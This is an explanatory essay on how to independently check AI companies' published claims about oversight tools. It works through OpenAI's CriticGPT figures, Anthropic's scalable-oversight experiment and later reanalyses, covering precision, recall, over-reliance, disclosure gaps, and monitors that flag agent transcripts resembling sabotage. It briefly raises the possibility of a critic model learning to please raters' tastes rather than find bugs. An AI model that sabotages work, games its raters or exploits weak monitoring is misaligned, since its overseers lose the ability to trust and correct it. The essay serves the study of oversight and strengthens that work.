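# Making AI companies' claims about oversight tools independently checkable

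## Oversight tools and the claims companies make for them

An oversight tool is software, usually an AI model, that helps a person find errors or misconduct in an AI system's output. AI companies build such tools for their own staff and contractors and sell some of them to customers. They also publish figures as evidence that the tools work, such as the share of planted bugs a tool caught or the share of its comments that led a programmer to change the code. Whether outsiders can check such a figure depends on what the company discloses about the test behind it.

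Much of the reviewing happens while a company trains a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), paid raters compare a model's answers and the company trains the model towards the ones they prefer, so a rater who misses an error ends up rewarding it. In many software projects, somebody other than the author reviews each pull request (a proposed change to the code) before it goes in, and AI systems now write many of those changes. People also review the work of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a company's computers with little supervision. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes how OpenAI and Anthropic do this. A second model, the monitor, reads transcripts of what the agents did and flags suspicious ones, and human reviewers decide whether anything was wrong and how to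 respond.

Reviewers now need help checking AI output, partly because its errors have become harder to see. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) explains that the company built a tool for this because, as ChatGPT grew more accurate, its remaining mistakes grew subtler and raters missed them. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI wrote in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) that the volume of AI-written code quickly exceeds what people can check thoroughly, and Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that reviewers skim many pull requests.

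Public records point the same way, though less firmly than one might like. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counted human review comments per thousand lines of code in open-source AI projects. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for changes made with AI and to 46% for other changes. Yet the share of non-AI changes that got a formal review held at about 80%, so people kept signing off and wrote less. In popular repositories, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review activity on 61.38% of the pull requests that AI agents had opened. (Somebody may still have read them, since reading leaves no trace.)

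### What a tool shows, and how to score it

OpenAI's 2024 announcement shows CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to write critiques, reviewing code written by ChatGPT. The code was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir", and it checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT highlighted that line and commented that the check was insecure because a folder with a similar name would pass it, as could a symbolic link, which is a file that redirects to another place. It also suggested a safer function. Commercial tools for code work similarly. Anthropic's *Code Review* posts its findings as comments on particular lines, each with a severity tag, and these findings don't approve or block the change.

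The same model can be a good or bad oversight tool depending on what it shows its users. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built a fact-checking assistant at Google DeepMind and tested showing raters different combinations of its search results, quotations from web pages, reasoning, verdict and confidence score. On items that the assistant had got wrong, raters who saw its reasoning and verdicts did worse than raters with no help, but raters who saw only search results and quotations did not.

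Any test of such a tool involves a reviewer, the person whose judgement the tool should improve, and a scorer, the person or model that decides whether a review was right, for example whether it caught a given bug. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) drew both from one pool of contractors in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, the research behind CriticGPT. Some contractors wrote critiques, and others scored critiques without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used models as scorers in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*. They had three language models vote on whether an AI reviewer's comment matched a known bug, and checked a sample of 40 by hand.

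Scorers' decisions feed two measures. Suppose a pull request contains ten bugs and the tool posts eight comments, six of which each describe a different real bug. Recall, the share of real errors that the tool reports, is six out of ten, or 60%. Precision, the share of reported errors that are real, is six out of eight, or 75%. A tool can buy recall with precision: a complaint about every line would catch nearly everything and be worthless. Trębacz and colleagues describe the balance they wanted as a sum for each comment:

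*P*(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

If catching a real bug early saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 5 (invented numbers), a comment is worth posting when its chance of being right exceeds 15/65, or about 23%. OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall in return for precision because it reasoned that programmers bypass a tool that raises too many false alarms. Recall is also hard to measure because it requires a list of all the errors. Nobody has that list for real code, so published recall figures nearly always cover only the errors somebody already knew about.

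### Five claims that sound like one

"The tool works" can mean any of these:

1. The tool finds errors.
2. Reviewers act on what it finds.
3. Reviewers with the tool judge better than reviewers without it.
4. Reviewers with the tool judge better than the tool alone.
5. The system under oversight becomes safer.

None of these claims implies the next. For example, a company might test its tool on 100 pull requests, each with one serious bug, and find that the tool alone points out 60 of the bugs while reviewers without it catch 50. The number that reviewers catch with the tool depends on how they treat its comments.

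| What reviewers do | Bugs caught through the tool | Bugs caught by their own search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the comments unread | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Accept most comments and stop searching | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Reject some correct comments and search a little | 50 | 6 | 56 |
| Accept nearly all correct comments and search the rest | 57 | 18 | 75 |

In the top row, the tool finds errors but nobody acts on them, perhaps because it buries each bug under remarks about style. There is now strong evidence that AI reviewers can detect errors. The best one that Yang and colleagues tested put 71.9% of known bugs in open-source projects among its top five comments, up from 47.7% for a model five months older. But *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects and found that programmers adopted only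 16.6% of code suggestions from AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% of those from people. That gap alone doesn't show whether programmers were ignoring good advice or rightly rejecting bad advice. Information about what happens after detection is also missing for monitoring. According to GovAI, Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks (transcripts the company has written to resemble sabotage by an agent), but not how many of those transcripts reach a human reviewer, since later filters can discard some of them.

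In the second row, reviewers catch exactly as many bugs as before, because they have stopped looking beyond the tool's findings. The tool still looks successful to the people using it, because reviewers accept 80% of its correct findings. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result. In its experiment, 29 developers reviewed small programs containing 48 planted issues, sometimes starting from a review by GPT-4. When they did, they kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 had raised and mostly commented on the lines it had already pointed to. They found a median of 50% of the planted issues, the same as without help. The automated reviews had listed 42% on average, so the developers added rather little.

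That experiment had only 24 reviews per condition, too few to detect a modest benefit. Given the standard error in the paper's regression, the odds of finding an issue could have halved or doubled. The experiment also used GPT-4, which is an old model. When the researchers gave developers a list of every planted issue and passed it off as machine-made, the developers kept nearly all of it and usually scored 100%, though they saved no time. A good enough tool does make assisted reviewers better than unassisted ones. The company has to measure whether a given tool is good enough, and cannot rely on a high acceptance rate instead.

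The third row is awkward for a company to report, because assisted reviewers caught more bugs than unassisted reviewers (56 to 50) but fewer than the tool alone (60). McAleese and colleagues found a similar pattern with CriticGPT. People working with it wrote fuller critiques than people working alone, but no fuller than the model's own. People may still help by removing false alarms, which a count of bugs caught leaves out. But *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of people checking court cases against legal requirements, found that people with an AI assistant generally did better than either the people or the assistant alone, a result that researchers call complementarity.

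In the bottom row, reviewers using the tool catch 75 bugs, more than the reviewers or the tool would catch alone. The company responds by letting its coding agents submit three times as many changes. Previously, 50 bugs reached users from 100 changes. Now only 25 get through per 100 changes, but with 300 changes, 75 reach users. The product is worse even though the claim about reviewers is true. In RLHF, it is just as uncertain whether catching more bugs leads to a better model. McAleese and colleagues wrote that they assumed it would because a direct test would cost too much.

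Average accuracy can also rise while accuracy falls where oversight matters most. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 safety-related items. In one form of assistance, Google's Gemini model split each question into parts and filled in the answers it was confident of. The accuracy of three-person committees rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but on the items that Gemini, answering separately, had got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The paper presents these as observational comparisons, so the assistance may not account for the whole difference. One cause of such a fall is over-reliance, in which reviewers accept the tool's verdict when they would have judged correctly alone. Over-reliance is most worrying where the tool and the system under review share blind spots, which may well happen when one company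 makes both. Trębacz and colleagues mention that OpenAI's code writer and code reviewer are the same underlying model.

### Who relies on the claims, and who tests them

The company is the first to rely on its own figures, using them to decide how closely people must read what its models produce. Customers make the same decision with less information. Regulators are affected because the law increasingly presumes that oversight is possible. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale*, published by Tech Policy Press, notes that the EU AI Act requires people to "effectively" oversee high-risk systems. A company could point to its tool as proof that they do. Other researchers build on published methods. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that investors and insurers also need to know whether safeguards exist.

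All of these claims depend on a test that the company ran on its own tool. The company picks the tasks, pays the reviewers and chooses what to publish. Brundage and colleagues call this companies "checking their own homework", and they observe that public information rarely reveals whether a company has softened or withheld a negative finding. A paper can mislead even if every number in it is correct. For example, a team might try its tool on four sets of tasks, see an improvement on one, and report only that one.

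Companies can fairly reply that they hold by far the best data, including the real errors, access to the real reviewers, and logs of what happened next. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that outside assessors often lack the access they would need. Companies also publish unfavourable results. Jain and colleagues tried nine forms of assistance on the items their model was least sure about, and only one significantly improved raters' accuracy. After the raters had gained practice, that one stopped helping, and the fullest display reduced their accuracy below its unaided level. Trębacz and colleagues disclosed that CriticGPT had not been suitable for practical deployment, and that one of their tests contained only problems people had already found.

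This shows that companies don't publish only good news, but it doesn't help a reader who has one favourable figure and wants to know what was left out, since a company that is candid in one paper may not be in the next. The company's better data is a reason to have outsiders check its own material instead of guessing without it. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) shows how much such a check can find. Jin and Chen had reported that language models reject more correct programs when asked to explain and fix the code as well as judge it, and they had released their programs, prompts and code. Farrag reran the study without contacting them and found a fault that a reader with only the paper could hardly have noticed: for one of the three benchmarks, the released checking code never ran the tests that were supposed to decide whether a program was correct.

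An outsider would need four disclosures to do the same for a company's oversight tool. The first is the task set, the items that reviewers judged, and where it came from. The AI reviewers that Yang and colleagues tested did much worse on one large company's private code than on open-source projects, with drops of up to 25.5%. The second, equally important, is the definition of an error. Farrag's models seemed to reject 20.3% of correct programs under the original scoring, but 5.9% after the programs were audited and their labels corrected. The third is the rater protocol, the written rules for recruiting, training, paying, timing and instructing reviewers and scorers, which shows what sort of people the tool helped. In the DeepMind study, unaided raters went from 75.1% to 82.7% correct between the first round and the last, which left a tool much less to add. The fourth is the baseline, the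 condition with which the company compared its assisted reviewers. Without it, nobody can tell whether catching 56 bugs out of 100 is six more than people catch alone or four fewer than the tool catches alone.

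## A published claim examined: OpenAI's CriticGPT

On June 27, 2024, OpenAI announced that people who had CriticGPT's help in reviewing ChatGPT's code "outperform those without help 60% of the time". A reader can trace much of the basis for that claim, because McAleese and colleagues published a detailed paper that includes the scoring form and an experiment that failed, though they did not publish the data. CriticGPT is therefore a good case for finding out how much an outsider can check from a candid paper alone.

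CriticGPT, now outdated, was a GPT-4 model that read short pieces of code. In 2024 OpenAI planned to bring models like it into RLHF, but the tool, which Trębacz and colleagues described in December 2025 as "designed for simpler tasks", did not suit deployment. Its scores provide almost no information about current code reviewers. The study is still worth examining because a company testing a newer tool has to make the same choices.

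### How the study worked

The test items came from the data OpenAI collects to train ChatGPT. Each began as a user's question and ChatGPT's answer. McAleese and colleagues selected answers in which Python made up at least half the lines and kept only the largest block of code from each.

Every test item contained at least one known bug. In one set, contractors had planted the bugs (seeded errors) and written a description of each. In the paper's example, a function should create a list of *n* separate lists. The contractor changes it to repeat a single list *n* times, so an edit to one alters them all. Contractors also tried their bugs on a critic model and looked for ones that it missed at least once in three attempts. If anything, this selection made the test harder for the models. The other set contained ChatGPT's own mistakes, taken from answers that a rater had already marked down, pointing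 out a clear problem.

The reviewers came from the pool of contractors who help train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about fifty minutes to write a critique. They could run the code, look things up in manuals and decline a task, which they did 4% of the time. Reviewers in the assisted condition started with CriticGPT's critique already filled in. They could keep, delete or reword its comments and add their own, but they mostly kept comments unchanged or deleted them. This is a strong form of help, because a reviewer who did nothing would have submitted the tool's own critique.

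The scorers, who came from the same pool and worked blind, saw four critiques of the same code side by side, along with the description of the known bug. For each critique they answered a set of questions on scales from 1 to 7:

- Did it point out the known bug?
- Did it miss any clear and severe problem?
- Did it contain a nitpick?
- Did it contain a fake problem?
- How concise was it?
- How good was it overall, relative to the others?

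Nobody scored their own critiques in the evaluation, which was sensible because contractors who rated their own work while producing training data had typically been too generous. More experienced staff also checked a random share of each contractor's tasks, with a median of 14%.

### What the 60% measures

Further down the announcement, OpenAI stated its claim more exactly, saying that a second trainer, chosen at random, "preferred" the assisted critique to the unassisted one more than 60% of the time. The paper's appendix gives the figure as 60.4%, and only for bugs that people had already found. So "outperform" means that a scorer gave one critique a higher overall mark than another.

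The team calculated the percentage by counting each comparison that the assisted critique won as one, each tie as a half and each loss as zero, then taking the average. Two equally good groups of critiques would each score 50%. A result of 60% could reflect 60 wins and 40 losses in 100 comparisons, or 50 wins, 20 ties and 30 losses. The percentage doesn't measure the size of each win, so the improvement could be slight or large. The short version of the result easily misleads. For example, heise online's *CriticGPT* reported that people who used CriticGPT performed 60 percent better.

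The paper gives an interval of 58.0 to 62.8 around the 60.4%, but this is a 69% interval, and most readers will expect the usual 95%. A 69% interval reaches about one standard error to either side of the estimate. (OpenAI's researchers had drawn error bars of one standard deviation before, in Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*.) A 95% interval reaches about 1.96 standard errors:

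60.4 ± 1.96 × 2.4 ≈ 56 to 65

That still excludes 50%, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the preference. But the true interval may be wider. The team calculated it with a bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the existing data and measures how much the result varies, but the paper doesn't specify whether they resampled items, scorers or single comparisons. The same person marks all six pairs from the four critiques on a screen, so resampling single comparisons would treat one person's judgments as six independent opinions.

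In the same table, critiques that CriticGPT wrote alone beat those of unassisted people 62.8% of the time, with a 95% interval of roughly 58 to 67. This changes the meaning of the first number. The 2.4-point gap between the tool and the assisted reviewers is well within the noise, and the table doesn't compare the two directly. Still, the overall scores show no sign that fifty minutes of a programmer's time improved on the tool's draft.

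Assisted reviewers wrote more comprehensive critiques than unassisted reviewers did, but not more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own, so the argument for keeping a person involved rests on false alarms. Assisted reviewers invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT did alone, but more than unassisted reviewers did. This is expected, since they deleted some of the tool's false claims and let others through, while unassisted reviewers never saw those claims. McAleese and colleagues could make CriticGPT more thorough or more cautious by adjusting its search for critiques, but assisted reviewers offered a better combination of thoroughness and accuracy than any setting the researchers tried. The researchers didn't know which balance would produce the best training data.

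Part of the gain in comprehensiveness may come from longer reviews. The team thinks people did worse than the models mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and less because they lacked specialist knowledge or the bugs were hard. A longer list of complaints is more likely to include the right one. Asking unassisted reviewers for more comments might have closed some of the gap, but the study didn't test this. A fuller review also doesn't always identify more of the serious problems. When Tufano and colleagues had developers start from a finished AI review, as the CriticGPT study did, the developers reported more minor issues but no additional serious ones.

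The overall mark has another weakness when applied to CriticGPT. OpenAI had trained the tool to earn high overall rankings from contractors, and contractors from the same pool gave the marks behind the 60%. If those contractors prefer a certain kind of critique, CriticGPT will have learned to produce it, whether or not it helps anyone find bugs. McAleese and colleagues knew of this risk, and planted bugs partly because style affects preferences and can make a model seem better than it is. For most of the project, their main measure was whether a critique caught the planted bug.

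OpenAI's announcement justified CriticGPT by pointing to subtle mistakes that trainers miss, but its headline figure was a preference rate on bugs that people had already found. The team itself found these bugs easier to spot and less severe than planted ones. The choice is still defensible, because CriticGPT had trained mostly on planted bugs, which made ChatGPT's own mistakes a less familiar and more realistic test. The results were also less flattering than those on planted bugs, where scorers preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. An analysis plan published in advance would have shown whether OpenAI had always intended to lead with this figure.

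The most direct measure would have been the share of known bugs that reviewers caught with and without help. The abstract states that assisted reviewers caught about as many bugs as the tool alone, but the paper's chart of planted bugs caught has bars only for unassisted people, ChatGPT and CriticGPT. Two years earlier, Saunders and colleagues had reported this kind of comparison for flaws in summaries. They asked people to write summaries with a hidden flaw, and other people then looked for faults, with or without eight critiques written by a model. The assisted group found the intended flaw 45% of the time and the control group 27%, each give or take 5 points. Those who had written the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted group's criticisms valid, against 73% for the control group, so the extra finds didn't come from accepting whatever the model proposed. OpenAI's *AI-written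 critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) gave the public both detection rates in one sentence that readers can understand without an appendix.

### Results missing from the announcement

The 60% depends on scorers' opinions. In another set of experiments, McAleese and colleagues used a firmer standard, automatic tests. They took difficult problems like those in programming competitions, had ChatGPT attempt each one many times, and paired a solution that passed the tests with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution without running the code. Some of them saw a model's critique of both solutions, but the critiques made no significant difference.

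The team called these results "broadly negative". They suspected the contest was uneven, because finding a correct solution had taken many attempts while the critic got only one try at each critique. They had also used an early critic without the later search procedure, and the contractors had less than half the usual time. So the experiment doesn't refute the 60% figure. But it used a test suite to determine who was right. That makes it the paper's most direct measurement of whether help improves a reviewer's judgement, yet the announcement doesn't mention it.

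The scorers also disagreed more than a single percentage shows. The team checked how often two scorers preferred the same critique out of a pair. They often disagreed on ordinary low-rated answers, where they had no description of a known bug. They agreed considerably more when the code had a planted bug and they could read a description of it. Of the separate questions, they agreed most on whether the critique had caught that bug. The 60% figure comes from answers containing ChatGPT's own mistakes, with descriptions attached, so the worst of this disagreement probably doesn't apply to it.

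The way scorers choose can also distort the result in either direction. If they sometimes choose at random, the preference rate moves towards 50% and understates a real advantage. For example, if they had guessed in a third of the comparisons, a true preference of about 66% in the rest would show up as 60.4%. A taste that scorers share raises both the preference rate and their agreement. Scorers with more expertise would not fully solve the problem. When Trębacz and colleagues hired very experienced engineers to evaluate the later code reviewer, the engineers still struggled to judge whether a comment on somebody else's code was correct.

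In the paper's other striking comparison, OpenAI ran a version of CriticGPT on a large part of the ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When the critique reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique at hand, and in 24% of these cases concluded that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

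These percentages have different denominators. The 6% is a share of the "flawless" answers that a second person reread, and the 24% is a share of those that CriticGPT had flagged. Suppose there are 1,000 such answers. A second person reading all of them would mark down about 60. The number that CriticGPT leads to depends on how many it flags:

| Answers flagged out of 1,000 | Problems confirmed at 24% | Second reader without the tool |
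|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24 | 60 |
| 250 | 60 | 60 |
| 500 | 120 | 60 |

The paper doesn't give the share of answers that CriticGPT flagged, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell which row is closest. In every row the contractors find four times as many problems per answer they read, which is a real saving if their verdicts are right. But unlike the second readers, those contractors had just read a critique arguing that the answer was faulty. Showing some contractors the flagged answers without the critique would have helped show how much of the difference came from CriticGPT's choice of answers and how much from its critiques persuading the contractors. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that CriticGPT had found errors in 24% of the "flawless" datasets, omitting that the figure covered only the answers CriticGPT had flagged.

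### What an outsider can check

Set out item by item, the paper is generous about procedure and gives almost nothing that would let anyone repeat the calculation.

| Part of the study | In the paper | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | Source of the items, the Python filter, the two kinds of bug | The items and their number |
| Known errors | How contractors planted or reported bugs | The bug descriptions |
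| Reviewers | Pool, median experience, median time, permitted aids | Their number, pay and training, and how the team decided who got help |
| Scorers | The form, the blinding, the ban on scoring one's own work | Their number, full instructions and individual scores |
| Baseline | Results for unassisted people and for the tool alone | A win rate for assisted reviewers against the tool |
| Analysis | The treatment of ties, the type of interval | The number of comparisons and of ties, and any plan made in advance |
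| Tool | Training method, search settings, sample critiques | A model that outsiders can run |

The left-hand disclosures are useful because they let a reader discover that the 60% is a preference rate, widen its interval and notice that the tool alone did as well. A reader can also check some of the paper's numbers against each other. The paper lists the total and average lengths of the training texts. Dividing the total by the average gives about 13,000 answers, some 7,300 of them with planted bugs. The same division gives about 22,000 model critiques for the answers with planted bugs, or three each, which matches the team's description of the procedure.

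A reader can't work out how many comparisons the test used from the interval around 60.4%. An interval that narrow would take roughly 430 independent comparisons without ties, but ties would lower that number and repeated use of the same scorers would raise it. A reader also can't tell whether the preference held across most contractors or came from a few enthusiasts.

Outsiders can directly judge CriticGPT's work only in a few samples, which use questions from an earlier, public study of code security. Any programmer can check these samples, and some reflect poorly on the model. One comment criticizes a program for opening files only for reading, though the task required nothing more. McAleese and colleagues warn that the model overstates some problems and that at least one comment describes a bug that doesn't exist. Readers can see from the samples what a false alarm looks like, but they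 can't estimate how often one occurs, because the samples are few and the team selected them.

Every figure also depends on contractors' judgements about which bugs were real and which of the tool's claims were invented. The team acknowledged that contractors may struggle to verify obscure claims. The tool was more accurate than the paper reports if they dismissed some real but obscure bugs as inventions, and less accurate if they believed some convincing inventions. An outside programmer could settle many of these cases by running the code, which is how Farrag found the fault in Jin and Chen's study.

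McAleese and colleagues explain in one sentence that they withheld the dataset because they had worked with real data used to train the production version of ChatGPT. This is a serious reason, since publishing the questions could expose what people had typed or help competitors. Saunders and colleagues had less of this problem in their earlier study of summaries, because its passages were short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. They released the critiques that people saw, used or wrote, along with their ratings and the intended flaws.

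But that reason explains only why the questions and the code are missing, not why the paper omits the number of test items, scorers and ties, or the share of "flawless" answers that CriticGPT flagged. OpenAI could also have released the scores without any of the text, in a file with one row per critique and code numbers for the item, the reviewer, the scorer and the condition. With that file, an outsider could have recalculated the 60.4%, compared assisted reviewers directly with the tool wherever the same scorer had seen both, and checked whether the interval was too narrow.

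## Reanalysis, reproduction, replication and audit: what each check needs

Recalculating OpenAI's 60.4% from a file of scores wouldn't show whether the scorers were right about the bugs, or whether a different group of programmers would benefit as much. Answering those questions requires other checks, each of which needs different material from the company.

We distinguish four kinds of check. In a reanalysis, other people make new calculations from the original data. In a reproduction, they rerun the original code and materials to see whether they get the same numbers. A replication is a new study of the same question, with new reviewers, new tasks or both. In an audit, someone from outside the company inspects its records, including unpublished ones.

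Some fields use "replicate" for rerunning the original materials and "reproduce" for doing a new study, while others do the reverse. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that awards badges to papers whose results other people have confirmed, switched from the first usage to the second in 2020. So when a company announces that outsiders have "reproduced" its result, readers still need to find out what those outsiders did.

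| Check | What the company must disclose | Errors it can expose | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reanalysis | Every judgement, including those of people it dropped, and a key to the data | Wrong sums, intervals that are too narrow, results that rest on a few people | Whether the judgements were right, or would come out the same again |
| Reproduction | Items, reference answers (the known errors that scorers look for), code, prompts, the exact model or its saved output | Faulty scripts, wrong reference answers, steps that differ from the paper | How other reviewers would behave |
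| Replication | The rater protocol, the materials and a usable version of the tool | Lucky results, and results that hold only for certain people or tasks | Why the new result differs, if it does |
| Audit | Raw logs, records of unpublished tests, access to staff | Shelved tests, discarded data, a tested tool that differs from the one in use | Whether the result holds outside the company |

Farrag's discovery shows why these checks can't replace one another. A spreadsheet of Jin and Chen's verdicts would have looked normal, and the skipped tests were visible only in the code. When a study is about people, reproduction covers only the automated parts. An outsider could regenerate a tool's comments and rerun the statistics, but couldn't regenerate the human reviewers' responses.

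Only an audit can uncover results the company left out. If the company ran two tests and published only the favourable one, outsiders could repeat that test for years without learning about the other. Preregistration, in which researchers deposit their plan before they see any data, makes some of these omissions visible to outsiders. The drawback of an audit is that everyone else has to trust the auditor, because they can't see the records themselves.

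### Reanalysing an Anthropic experiment

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people could get reliable answers from an unreliable model just by chatting with it. "Scalable oversight" means supervising AI systems in a way that still works when they are better at the task than their supervisors. The Anthropic team used two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU consists largely of practice exam questions, many in specialised subjects. QuALITY tests understanding of stories about 5,000 words long, and participants had only five minutes per question, so they had to rely on the model to find the relevant passages.

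| Share of correct answers | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People chatting with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

On both tasks, the participants and the model together did much better than either did alone. Participants said they asked the model for separate facts before asking for an answer, put each option to it as a true-or-false question, and restarted the conversation to see whether it contradicted itself. This questioning seemed to explain their success.

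Only five people took part in each task, answering 100 questions with the model and a different 100 without it, and the team left one person out of each group. Those two had scored 84% and 89% unaided, far above the others, and the experiment was meant to simulate supervisors who know less than the model. Bowman and colleagues acknowledged that leaving them out made it harder to notice cases in which the model doesn't help. Including them would raise the unaided averages to about 63% and 57%. The paper doesn't give their scores with the model, so readers can't calculate how including them would change the improvement, though anyone with the full data could do so quickly.

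The team had at least warned participants in its instructions that their conversations might eventually become public, and the paper includes two randomly chosen conversations for each task.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, later reanalysed data from the experiment, together with a second dataset from a repeat of it. They thanked Bowman for access to the data, so this check, unlike Farrag's, relied on the original researchers' help. They counted how many messages people had sent the model before answering. On the exam questions, people had sent an average of 5.60 messages before wrong answers and 4.52 before right ones. The gap was wider in the second dataset, at 5.80 against 3.61. This is the opposite of what might be expected if cross-examination produced the right answers. The reading questions showed no such pattern. In the original data, the averages were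 4.54 messages for wrong answers and 4.53 for right ones, and the small gap in the second dataset could easily be chance.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants may have followed a simpler rule on the exam questions: answer if you know, and otherwise go with the model. Some rough arithmetic shows how far that rule could take them. Suppose people know a share *k* of the answers and guess blindly among four options on the rest. To score 57.2% alone, they must know about 43%:

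*k* + (1 − *k*) × 0.25 = 0.572, so *k* ≈ 0.43

Now let them accept the model's answer instead of guessing, and suppose the model is right on those questions as often as it is overall:

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.756

That gives 75.6%, and the experiment found 75.4%. The match is partly luck, because questions that people can't answer are probably harder for the model too, and real people have hunches as well as knowledge. Still, the calculation shows that a person and a model together can outscore either alone without the person catching any of the model's mistakes. For the reading task, the same calculation gives 72%, almost five points below the actual result, so participants may have been doing something more useful there, such as checking the model's quotations against the story.

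It matters which explanation is right, because people who are good at questioning a model might still catch its errors when it has much more knowledge than they do, while those who only add their own knowledge will have less and less to add.

The message counts don't prove that the simpler explanation is right. Hard questions would produce the same pattern, since people talk longer about them and also get more of them wrong. If chatting raised accuracy on hard questions from 30% to 60%, while easy ones stayed at 90% after a quick exchange, long conversations would have more wrong answers even though they had helped.

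The statistics are also weaker than they look, because the tests treat the roughly 400 conversations in the original data as independent, although they come from four people answering the same 100 questions. One talkative participant with poor general knowledge could create much of the difference. The second dataset makes this less likely, but the analysis was still exploratory, meaning the researchers hadn't committed to it beforehand.

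The most useful evidence would be each person's own answer before the chat began. Participants answered one set of questions with the model and another without it, so the original team never recorded those answers, and reanalysis can't recover them.

There is also a smaller discrepancy in conversation length. The Anthropic paper reports an average of 10.9 turns per conversation for the exam questions and 6.3 for the reading questions. The averages in the reanalysis imply about 4.8 and 4.5 messages from the person. Doubling these to include the model's replies gives 9.6 and 9.1, which is fairly close to the paper's figure for the exam questions but well above it for the reading questions. The two teams probably counted differently. A key explaining each column of the data would save the next person from guessing.

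### Two new experiments

Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments of their own, choosing questions that participants probably could not answer from memory. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine (surgery in the second experiment) and Lojban, an invented language with few speakers. Each question had two possible answers.

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each. They gave an estimate, chatted with a model, and then revised their estimate. The researchers had asked the model every question beforehand and gave each participant three that it had answered correctly and one that it hadn't. Copying the model's answers would therefore have scored 75%. Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both options before chatting.

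Participants started only a little above chance, and chatting raised their accuracy to 71%, which was still significantly below the model alone. They correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong, but their overall score implies that they missed roughly 100 of the 576 that it had got right. They therefore lost more correct answers than they gained by catching the model's errors.

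The researchers read all 72 successful conversations. The participant reported already knowing the answer in only one, so the questions had largely ruled out the "answer if you know" strategy. In 40, people got the model to contradict itself, combined what they learned from different questions, or both, the kind of skill the Anthropic participants had described. In another 20, the model simply supported the right answer during the chat, after choosing the wrong one earlier.

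Reading arguments for both sides made no significant difference to overall improvement. It was associated with higher accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong, but this finding was also exploratory.

The second experiment gave people far more time. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers read GPT-4's answer, which was again correct 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to check its answer. Those with the list scored 73% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be chance. Experts had judged that only about 40% of the suggestions would usefully guide a non-expert, which may explain why the list didn't help. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research,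 even when the answer was wrong.

A separate group of ten, who researched the questions without AI help, averaged 73%. Two of them beat all 106 people in the main experiment. Ten is far too few for a reliable comparison, and the researchers hadn't planned this group in advance, but the result is a reason to doubt that the model's answer got people to 74%.

None of this refutes the Anthropic result. The new experiments used other models, harder subjects and two options instead of four. Bowman and colleagues also revealed the correct answer after each question, which the new experiments didn't do. Any of these changes could explain the different outcome. The first experiment is best read as a test of whether chatting with a model also helps people on questions they know little about. Chatting raised their accuracy but didn't make them more accurate than the model.

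That first experiment would be hard to run again from the paper alone. According to the introduction, GPT-4 was 75% accurate on the questions and wrote the arguments, but according to the methods, people talked to GPT-3.5 and read arguments it had written. This is probably a writing error, but anyone trying to reproduce the study would have to ask which model to use.

### What software engineers learned from repeating experiments

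Software engineering researchers were testing ways to help people find errors long before language models could do it. Many of their experiments concerned reading techniques, which are step-by-step procedures for checking a document or a piece of code. They had trouble generalising from a single experiment. *Building Knowledge through Families of Experiments* (Basili, Shull and Lanubile, 1999) explains that results depend on so many circumstances that nobody can assume they hold elsewhere. One of its examples is a 1976 experiment in which Basili and a colleague compared disciplined programming teams with less organised ones in a university class. Nobody repeated the experiment, so nobody learned whether the findings applied to professionals or to teams of more than three.

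Their remedy was a family of experiments, a series of related studies that record the same circumstances and deliberately vary some of them. One example is the work on perspective-based reading, a technique in which each reviewer checks a requirements document from the point of view of one kind of user. The researchers later wrote a more detailed version of the procedure, expecting it to help inexperienced reviewers. Those reviewers found it confusing, and very experienced ones also did worse, perhaps because it interfered with their usual habits. Only reviewers with moderate experience benefited. A company that tests an oversight tool on one pool of contractors could easily miss a pattern like that.

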